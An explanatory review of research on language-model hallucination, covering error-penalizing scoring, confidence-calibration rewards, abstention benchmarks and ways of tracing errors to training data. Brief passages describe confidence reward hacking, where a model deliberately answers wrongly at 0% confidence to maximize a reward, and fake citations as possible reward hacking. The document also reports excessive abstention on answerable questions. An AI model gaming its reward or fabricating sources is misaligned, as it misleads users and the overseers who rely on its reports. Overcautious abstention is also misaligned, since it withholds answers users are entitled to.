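| Penalty *L* | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score for answering at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | +0.6 |
| 1 | Above 50% | +0.2 |
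| 3 | Above 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | Above 90% | −3.0 |

The model should answer if the penalty for an error is 1 and abstain if it is 3. No single penalty suits every use, since a wrong expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do in exams.

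### The open-rubric experiment

To find out whether open rubrics would encourage developers to reduce hallucinations, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy on four leading models from 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and judged whether its two answers were consistent. The system gave the first answer if they were and abstained if they were not.

With no scoring rule in the prompt, the check worked but made the models look worse. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate fell from about 28% to 9%, and GPT-5's from about 44% to 14%, but accuracy fell for all four models. In the table, each cell gives the result without the check and then with it:

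| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Score, stated penalty of 0 | Score, stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. The gain at a penalty of 0 is less impressive than it looks because it came from a different check. Abstaining could not help there, so the model picked the better of its two answers.

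Much of the benefit also came from the penalty itself, whether or not the prompt stated it. When the researchers deducted a point per error without telling the models, the check still raised all four scores, including GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28. But stating the rule did change the models' behaviour. Without the check, GPT-5 scored 0.18 when the prompt mentioned the penalty and 0.05 when it did not. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it to guess, although its knowledge had not changed.

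The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

### Training on right and wrong answers

Better tests would change models only by influencing developers' decisions. Researchers have also tried to change what training rewards. One simple approach is to collect a model's answers, label them right or wrong, and fine-tune the model on the labels so that it learns when to express doubt.

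Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Know More, Know Clearer*, tried an existing method of this kind on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They then gave the model questions with and without known answers and encouraged it to answer "unknown" where appropriate. It declined 98.16% of the unanswerable questions but also 97.95% of the answerable ones, so it had learned to abstain but not when to do so. Chen and colleagues were comparing the method with their own, so someone who tuned it more carefully might get better results.

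One method uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. An extra term concentrates the model's token probabilities after a correct answer and spreads them out after a wrong one. The resulting model declined 37% of the answerable questions, but it recognized unanswerable ones better than the original model did. The extra term did not reduce average accuracy on 11 question sets, which was 45.0%, compared with 43.9% for the same training without the term. For a Llama model, the figures were 51.4% and 49.7%.

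### Rewards for accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it has the same flaw as right-or-wrong tests. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* with each answer and added a penalty based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome:

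reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)², where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 60% confidence, its average reward is 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. If it states 100%, the average is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.20. In general, the average reward is highest when the model states the true probability *p*, and it then equals *p*². Because *p*² grows with *p*, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

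The correctness term is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, an answer given with an honest 60% confidence scores −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores 0, the highest possible reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and derive which rewards prevent it. If the Brier penalty is multiplied by a factor *k*, the combined reward is safe only when *k* is at most 1. At *k* = 2, an honest answer with a 25% chance of being right scores −0.125 on average, so a deliberate error still scores higher. Their experiments showed that this hacking can occur on some of the questions in ordinary datasets, and that the safe rewards resisted it.

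They also prove that these rewards are closely related to the error penalties of Kalai and colleagues. One answer can be graded at every possible confidence threshold *t*, with the model answering wherever its stated confidence exceeds *t*. If each threshold has a weight of 2(1 − *t*), the scores add up to exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Training on that reward therefore amounts to training on a range of penalties at once.

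Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would sometimes lack information. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions, including trivia, science and maths. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy:

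| Reward in training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Adding the Brier term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one percentage point and almost eliminated the calibration error. Calibration also improved on question sets from other subjects, but the error there was still large, at 0.21. Rewarding correctness alone made calibration on those sets worse than before training, as expected from the incentive argument. The resulting model's confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.50. The model trained with the Brier term reached 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other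 sets.

Prompting the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even without writing such an analysis.

In one variant, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by another model, DeepSeek-R1, before training it on maths problems. This gave the best calibration of all, but accuracy on subjects outside maths fell to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. They suspect that the fine-tuning made the model forget some of what it knew. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning.

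A model with calibrated confidence still needs a threshold below which it abstains. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time, and have no calibration error.

### Tuning a model to recognize what it knows

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) used trivia questions to train models on the AwarenessBench task. A model answers a question in one conversation and judges in another, with "Yes" or "No", whether it knows the answer. "Yes" earns 2 points if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. "No" earns 1 point either way, so deliberately failing a question brings no advantage.

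The reward depends on two separate conversations, which makes it awkward for standard training methods, so Park and colleagues used an evolution strategy. They created many copies of the model, added random noise to the weights of each, and scored them all. They then moved the original weights towards the copies that scored best, and repeated the process.

They measured the result with *d*′, a statistic from psychology that is 0 when "Yes" is equally common for right and wrong answers and grows as "Yes" becomes more common for right answers than for wrong ones. Unlike AwarenessBench's score, *d*′ gives a model no credit for always giving the same judgement. Gemini 3 Flash output "Yes" for 96% of questions and judged its own answers correctly on 90.7%, but its *d*′ was only 0.68.

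| Qwen2.5 model | *d*′ before → after | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.20 → 0.93 | 42.9% → 41.9% |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.29 → 1.02 | 35.7% → 51.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.64 → 0.94 | 50.4% → 60.7% |

The smallest model lost a percentage point of accuracy, and the other two gained. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model output "Yes" for 23% of the questions it answered correctly and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, it did so for 71% and 31%. Its *d*′ was then slightly higher than those of GPT 5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95), although these models answered far more questions correctly. But only 70% of the answers for which it output "Yes" were right, so a system that relied on these judgements would still lose points at a penalty of 3.

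The skill transferred to a different format. Park and colleagues put both tasks in one prompt, which told the model to return "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. The 3-billion-parameter model had never trained on this prompt, but it made the right choice on 78% of questions, up from 60%.

Park and colleagues also tested whether self-judgement transfers to new facts. They taught the smallest model facts about invented events, then trained its self-judgement only on ordinary trivia. For questions about the invented events, *d*′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65. They conclude that the model draws on its internal state and not on how familiar a topic sounds. That conclusion may be too strong, because they had taught the model only half of the question-answer pairs, and it answered about half of the questions correctly. If the test included both halves, the model might have been recognizing questions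 it had trained on, which is also a kind of familiarity.

All these training experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters. They show that changing the reward can change how a model expresses doubt, but not how large the effect would be in a leading commercial model.

### Do the theorems apply after post-training?

The lower limits hold for any model, but they are informative only when *δ* is small, and post-training can make it large. Suppose 99% of the training texts that discuss a certain person's birthday give the date and 1% say it is unknown. A model that always writes "unknown" makes no errors, but it writes this 100% of the time instead of 1%, so *δ* is 0.99 and the theorem no longer rules out an error rate of zero.

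Kalai and colleagues accept this consequence, and write that well-trained assistants *should* be poorly calibrated in this sense. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the work, Vempala (2025) explained that post-training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero. The theorems therefore explain where hallucinations come from, but not why they persist. Post-training can move a model away from simply imitating text, as with the "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is on by default in conversations.

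*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee some hallucination, which bad incentives then amplify. This can be true only of models that still answer questions, since a model that always abstains never hallucinates. But such a model is useless, and abstaining selectively requires a good estimate of which answers are wrong. Penalizing errors therefore does little about self-consistent errors, which models tend to make with high confidence.

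A model can avoid errors by restricting itself to what it has seen in training, but it then also gives up some correct statements. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues cites theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text.

### How much do benchmarks influence training?

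The claim that benchmarks cause hallucination to persist has less direct support than the theorems do. Kalai and colleagues show that most prominent tests reward guessing, and argue that developers optimize for test scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. But they do not measure how strongly these scores influence any company's training. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI released it even though it abstained on most SimpleQA questions, which lowered its accuracy.

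Some tests already penalize errors, including AA-Omniscience and the "net score" that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.6, which deducts a point for each wrong answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that adding such tests is not enough while the main scoreboards still reward lucky guesses. Open rubrics state the penalty for a wrong answer, but users rarely state how serious an error would be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A model that follows a stated penalty well may therefore still misjudge the stakes of an ordinary question.

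Training rewards can also encourage guessing, even without a leaderboard. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* points to reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer, and to language models that grade other models' answers. If either gives higher scores to long, confident answers, training will produce more of them, whether or not they are true.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested this idea with 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The study compared 12 openly available models at different stages of training, and Naboulsi registered the predictions in advance. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models but not in most base models. A preference model given only surface features of the citations, and not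 whether they were real, favoured the post-trained output 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations.

These results are consistent with training that rewards answers that merely look well sourced. But Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it did not. Another possible explanation is that post-trained models might be better at following instructions, including requests for sources they cannot supply. Naboulsi concludes that the reward may be the cause, but that proving it would require changing the reward during training. Damani and colleagues changed the reward and found a large effect on stated confidence, but they did not study citations or the influence of public benchmarks.

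## How often do current language models admit ignorance?

A test that deducts points for wrong answers can show how often a model guesses when it could abstain. The most recent results come from AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs on new models as developers release them. All its questions have answers, so it measures whether models recognize gaps in their knowledge. Other benchmarks use questions that nobody could answer, but they have mostly tested older or smaller models.

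### AA-Omniscience

The original version of *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or removed ambiguous ones. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8. A grading model counts "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a statement of uncertainty as not attempted.

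The tested model has no search engine. Its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. If *c* answers are correct, *p* partially correct and *i* incorrect, and the model abstains *a* times, the three measures are

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

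The net score deducts one point per error, so answering raises the score on average if the answer is more likely right than wrong. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to get right.

In November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, which works out to 49 wrong answers per 100 questions and a net score of about −10.

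The last two columns of this table follow from the published scores, leaving out partially correct answers:

| Model and date | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, November 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49 | 56% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | 48% | 31 | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, November 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22 | 58% |
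| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 73% | 24 | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 (new questions) | 79% | about 57% | 12 | 13% |

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tested 36 models and found that Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, yet more than half of its answers were wrong. Even a cautious model with so little knowledge would make many errors on the few questions it attempted. The overall rankings also hid differences between subjects. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health.

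### Scores in December 2026

The last row of the table comes from a different set of 3,000 questions, version 1.1, which the company introduced in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it dropped questions that had become too easy, removed the 600 it had made public, corrected others and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. But because the new questions are harder, the improvement from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is probably real.

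In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on both accuracy, at 79%, and net score, at 67. Accuracy minus net score gives the share of wrong answers, about 12%. Fable 5.2 therefore gave wrong answers to roughly 12/21, or 57%, of the questions it didn't get right. Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be between about 51% and 63%. The same calculation gives 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus, close to its published 48%. Some of the answers credited to Fable 5.2 may have come from another Claude model, because the tested setup can pass it questions that trigger Fable 5.2's safety filters.

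Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google, had the same rate after rounding. Carbon therefore gave wrong answers to at most 4 of every 100 questions, compared with about 12 for Fable 5.2. It also answered fewer questions, possibly because it had less knowledge. Three settings of Fable 5.2 took the top three places on net score, the third with 64, so Carbon's accuracy was at most about 66%.

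Which of the two is better depends on how harmful an error is. Suppose Carbon got 50% of the questions right and 2% wrong. With one point deducted per error, it would score 48 and Fable 5.2 would score 67. With three points deducted, they would be almost level, at 44 and 43. With nine, Carbon would score 32 and Fable 5.2 would score −29, though it might abstain more if its instructions stated that penalty.

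### Knowledge and caution

Developers can improve a model's knowledge and its tendency to abstain separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Accuracy fell only from 56% to 55% on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* scoreboard. The newer model gave about 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions.

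Fable 5.1 admits ignorance less often than Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, while its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per 100 questions, it gave 1.8 more correct answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so its net score stayed the same. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 even though it answered more often when uncertain.

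A small model can get a low hallucination rate by abstaining often. LFM3-1.7B, with only 1.7 billion parameters, had the third-lowest rate in December 2026, at 8%. A model that size can't store many specialist facts, so it presumably abstained on most of the test. Jackson and colleagues suggest that cautious models with little knowledge may still suit systems that can pass a question to a search engine when the model abstains.

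The hallucination rate can also get worse when a model learns something. Suppose a model answers 79 of 100 questions correctly and 12 wrongly, and abstains on 9. Its hallucination rate is 57%, because 12 of the 21 questions it didn't answer correctly were errors. If it learns the answer to one of the 9, the rate rises to 60%, or 12 of 20. Its net score rises by one point, as it should.

This affects the company's Intelligence Index, a widely followed overall ranking, which gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to 1 minus the hallucination rate. In the example, the model would gain 0.10 points for the extra correct answer and lose 0.14 for the higher hallucination rate. Even so, the ranking now penalizes wrong guesses, the kind of change to the main scoreboards that Kalai and colleagues called for.

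### AbstentionBench

Some questions can't be answered as asked, however much a model knows. For example, a dog's owner might ask how much prednisone to give for a prescription of 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some lack necessary information, as in the dog example, while others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, ask about events after the model's training or have no known answer.

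One study measured how often 20 models abstained when they should have, counting a request for clarification as abstention. The rate ranged from nearly always on a set of questions with no known answer to almost never on medical questions with missing details. Larger models were hardly better; for example, Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often.

Training models to reason made them worse at admitting ignorance. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that abstention dropped by 24% on average, even on maths and science questions, which reasoning training targets. Letting one of the models reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable problems but either left abstention unchanged or reduced it. The models often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning and then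 gave a definite final answer, much as in the study of unsolvable maths problems by Liu, Liu and colleagues.

Rewarding models for correct answers may make them less likely to abstain. The Tülu 3 models are available at several stages of training. The early stages, which used example answers and human preferences, improved abstention on most kinds of question. The last stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, reduced it.

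The 24% figure comes from two models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, though it is often quoted as a fact about reasoning models in general. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when the researchers varied its reasoning effort. All the models in AbstentionBench date from 2025 or earlier, so applying the figure to Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 would require a new test.

### Invented concepts

In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up 62,411 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" (from "nuclear chemistry") and the "Battle for Wagner". They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Then they asked 23 models, including some newer ones, about the rest and counted every response that was not an abstention as a hallucination.

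The wording of the question made a large difference. These are the hallucination rates for a sample of the invented terms:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7% | 37% | 7% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 2% | 41% | 31% | 44% |
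| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash almost always recognized that a made-up term didn't exist when asked directly, but it explained the meaning of two in five such terms when the question assumed they existed. Models tend to accept this assumption, so a user who suspects that a term is made up should first ask whether it exists.

The hallucination rates for meaning may be somewhat too high. One of the invented terms, "levamisole dermatitis", combines a real drug with a real condition, so a model could sensibly infer that it means skin inflammation caused by the drug. That answer would count as a hallucination unless the model presented it as a guess.

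Jung and Gonen report that reasoning models hallucinated more than others, in line with AbstentionBench. Their evidence is weaker than AbstentionBench's, because they did not compare each reasoning model with its version from before reasoning training. More reasoning helped GPT-OSS-20B, as the table shows. Newer or larger models were not reliably better either. Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash on most of the questions, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 explained 51% of the invented terms, compared with 26% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

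How often a model abstains on invented concepts, such as entermolecule chemistry, is probably related to how often it abstains on rare concepts that do exist. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of concept, abstention on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with abstention on rare ones, but only 0.31 with abstention on common ones.

A response that abstains can still contain false statements. Qwen 3 8B correctly wrote that it knew of no "Delta Air train crash", but then described a Delta plane grounded by a train derailment near Atlanta's airport. Jung and Gonen marked this description as a hallucination. They checked 64 abstentions by hand and found false or invented details in 11.

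### Searching for answers that do not exist

A search engine might supply knowledge that a model lacks. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions included "How many eggs do tigers lay?" and "What is the capital of Georgia?", where "Georgia" could mean the country or the US state.

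Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper reports these as relative changes of 24.0% and 12.8%. More than half of the drop in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate fell from 61% to 28%. The other eight models fell only from about 53% to 50% on average and gained about as much accuracy as the overall average, so for most models search did much more good than harm on this test.

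Models had the most trouble with ambiguous and incomplete questions, abstaining on only 28% of them without search and 22% with it. A search for Georgia's capital will find many pages about Atlanta or Tbilisi, but those pages don't show that the user might have meant the other place.

Xie and colleagues say a model is over-searching when it keeps searching after further results have stopped helping. When they let OpenAI's o4-mini search up to 19 times, its accuracy levelled off after about 7 searches, while its abstention kept getting worse and its costs kept rising. They also report that more reasoning effort reduced o4-mini's abstention, but the drop from 46.6% to 45.4% on about 600 unanswerable questions could easily be chance.

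Jung and Gonen noticed the opposite effect in commercial chatbots, where web search often helped models abstain when asked about invented concepts. The two findings are compatible because a search for an invented term usually finds nothing, which is a strong hint that the term isn't real, whereas a search about a real place or person nearly always finds something. Xie and colleagues likewise found that models abstained more when the search results included evidence that there was no answer.

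### Excessive abstention

A model that never answers makes no errors, so a test of abstention also needs questions that the model ought to answer. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know2Guess*, combined 960 questions from public collections with 240 that have no supported answer, because they concern invented things, assert unsupported connections or leave out necessary details. They tested nine openly available models with at most 24 billion parameters. The last column, for four of these models, follows from the two before it:

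| Model | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable ones | Answered them correctly | Answered them wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 36% | 34% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92% | 6% | 48% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 94% | 4% | 44% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11% | 0% | 41% | 58% |

Qwen3-8B would get a perfect score if only unanswerable questions counted. Meng and colleagues rank Qwen3.5-9B first because it rarely abstained on answerable questions. But their main score gives a point for each correct answer or correct abstention and deducts nothing for errors, so a wrong answer to an answerable question scores the same as an abstention. Under AA-Omniscience's scoring rule, the order would reverse, with Qwen3-8B getting about 4 and Qwen3.5-9B about 0.

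An abstention by Qwen3-8B is clearly excessive only if the model would otherwise have answered correctly. Meng and colleagues call its abstentions on answerable questions unnecessary, but many may concern facts the model never learned, in which case it was right to abstain. To find out, someone would have to make the model answer those questions and count how many it got right.

The high figures for unanswerable questions may also overstate how well models detect what they do not know. A simple program that looked only at words and letter patterns distinguished the unanswerable questions from the others with an AUROC of 0.98, partly because words such as "observatory" and "composer" were more common in the unanswerable ones. A model could use the same clues without detecting any limit to its knowledge.

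In PhantomBench, the models that abstained most on invented concepts, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on common real ones, so some of their apparent skill at spotting invented concepts is general caution.

Instructions can change how cautious a model is without any retraining. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a prompt describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without significantly reducing the share of abstentions that were appropriate. The effect of wording also makes models harder to compare. In Know2Guess, changing the prompt moved Llama 3 8B's overall score by as much as 16 percentage points, more than the 12-point gap between it and Qwen3-8B under the standard prompt.

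## How can a mistake be traced to its cause?

When a system gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, its developers need to know what to change. This suggests a definition of a cause: a factor whose change would have removed the error, with everything else left alone. The most direct way to confirm a cause is therefore to make the change and run the system again. Common causes include the following, mostly with examples from the cat-dog classifier:

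| Cause | Example | Change that should remove the error |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | The training set contains no foxes | Add labelled foxes and a third label |
| Wrong labels | Someone labelled hundreds of spaniels "cat" | Correct the labels and retrain |
| Misleading cue | Most training dogs stand on grass, so a cat on a lawn becomes a "dog" | Replace the grass with another background |
| Changed environment | The camera now also runs at night | Add a lamp, or train on night images |
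| Reasoning slip | A language model skips an item while counting a list | Correct that step and let the model continue |
| Faulty component | A dirty lens blurs every image | Clean the lens |

An error can have more than one cause, if a cause is anything whose change would have prevented the error. For example, if either adding a lamp or training on night photographs would have prevented a mistake, both the darkness and the missing data caused it. A cause can also lie inside the network. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, suppressing a few features in the familiarity circuit stopped the model from making up an answer.

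### Groups of related errors

Developers can rarely find the cause of an error by looking at it alone, so they look for groups of errors with something in common. One way is to train a second model to predict the mistakes of the first, such as an image classifier. They run the classifier on labelled images that it did not train on, mark each answer right or wrong, and train the second model to predict the mark from the time of day, the camera used or the features that the classifier computes from the image. The images have to be new because a network gets nearly all its training images right, which leaves few errors to learn from. If the second model is a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, each branch describes a group, such as "at night, from the rear camera".

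Often nobody has recorded details such as the time of day when an image was taken. Automatic slice discovery instead clusters images that lie close together in feature space and looks for clusters, or slices, with many errors. Some versions also use the true and predicted labels, so that images with the same kind of mistake are grouped together. A person can then look through a slice and name what its images share, or a model such as CLIP can suggest a phrase that fits them better than it fits the other images.

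Suppose a classifier mislabels 50 of 1,000 images. Forty of the images are night scenes, and it gets 16 of those wrong. Its error rate is therefore 40% on night scenes and about 3.5% on the rest. If the errors were spread evenly, only about two would fall in night scenes, so chance is very unlikely to explain 16.

Smaller differences are less convincing, because slice discovery examines many groups. A random group of 40 images has about a 1.2% chance of containing six or more of the 50 errors, so a search through 1,000 such groups would find about a dozen by chance. Developers should check a suspicious slice on images not used in the search.

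Even a real slice shows only where the classifier fails, not why. The night scenes might come from a different camera, show more people in dark clothes, or have worse labels because the annotators could not see properly. The error counts fit all these explanations, and each needs a different fix. The developers could darken the daytime images and measure how much the error rate rises. If it hardly changes, darkness alone is not the cause.

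### Influence functions

Developers can also ask whether an error would have occurred if a particular training example had been missing. Retraining the model without each example in turn would answer this, but it takes too much computation. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the usual alternative, which comes from 1970s statistics and estimates the effect from the finished model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the influence of a training example *z* on an output *z*′ as

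influence(*z*, *z*′) = ∇L(*z*′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

Here L is the loss, and the gradient ∇L(*z*) lists how the loss on *z* changes as each weight changes. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. The formula uses its inverse because removing an example moves the weights farther in flat directions than in steep ones. Dividing the influence by the number of training examples gives the estimated change in the loss on *z*′ if *z* were removed. A negative value means that removing *z* would lower the loss on *z*′, as one would expect if *z* had a wrong label.

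For example, suppose a model with a single weight predicts the same waiting time for every patient at a clinic. Of its 100 training examples, 99 average 20 minutes and one was mistyped as 120, so the model predicts 21 minutes. If the loss is half the squared error, H is 1. The gradient is 21 − 10 = 11 for a patient who waited 10 minutes, and 21 − 120 = −99 for the typing error. The estimated effect of removing the typing error on the patient's loss is 11 × (−99) / 100, or about −10.9. Retraining without it would change the prediction to 20 and lower the patient's loss from 60.5 to 50, a change of −10.5.

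The estimate is much less reliable for large networks. The Hessian of a network with 100 million weights has 10¹⁶ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training ended at a minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers usually stop training earlier, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. Removing examples one at a time can also miss the effect of a group. If ten documents make the same false claim, removing any one of them may change nothing.

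### Tracing language-model outputs to training data

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the training text that led to a model's answer. They trained small GPT-2-type language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each grammatical pattern or set of facts, they trained one model on all the text and another without the sentences that should teach it. They then kept the test items that only the first model got right, since the removed sentences were probably why it got them right. For each item, they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed ones.

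With the best approximation of the Hessian, the share was 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For facts, it was at most 35% with one collection of training text and 26% with Wikipedia. Keyword search found the reflexive pronouns perfectly but did worse than influence functions on facts.

For a fact linking Paris and France, an influential sentence typically mentioned only one of the two names. With Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one name, and 19% contained both. The ranking may still be right, because a model may output "Paris" partly because the name appeared so often in its training data. But someone looking for the document from which the model learned a fact would mostly find other documents.

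The evidence for larger models is no better. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. Influence functions also rank only examples in the training data, so if a model is wrong because an example was missing, the ranking will not include it.

Removing influential text and retraining the model provides stronger evidence. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this for 15 grammatical patterns, after setting aside the sentences that showed each pattern directly. Removing the most influential of the other sentences lowered accuracy more than removing an equal number at random. The influence scores therefore identified a group of sentences that mattered, though the scores may be unreliable for any single sentence.

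### Gilpin's reasonableness monitors

Training data can't explain an error that comes from a broken sensor or from two components that disagree. Gilpin (2020), in *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, designed an architecture for such cases, modelled on committees whose members check each other's work. It has three stages:

1. The system translates the output of each part into simple statements, such as "a large object is moving nearby".
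2. A reasonableness monitor compares these statements with rules and a database of common sense, then outputs a judgement with reasons. It would reject a report of a mailbox crossing the street.
3. An explanation synthesizer compares the reasons from all the parts. If they conflict, it uses a list of priorities, starting with passenger safety, to determine which part to discount.

In Gilpin's rules, a passenger is safe if the car keeps a steady speed and direction and no object is a threat. A threat is any object that is large, nearby and moving.

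The main example is a March 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian walking with a bicycle. The car's radar and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, detected the pedestrian about six seconds before impact. The software classified the pedestrian first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle.

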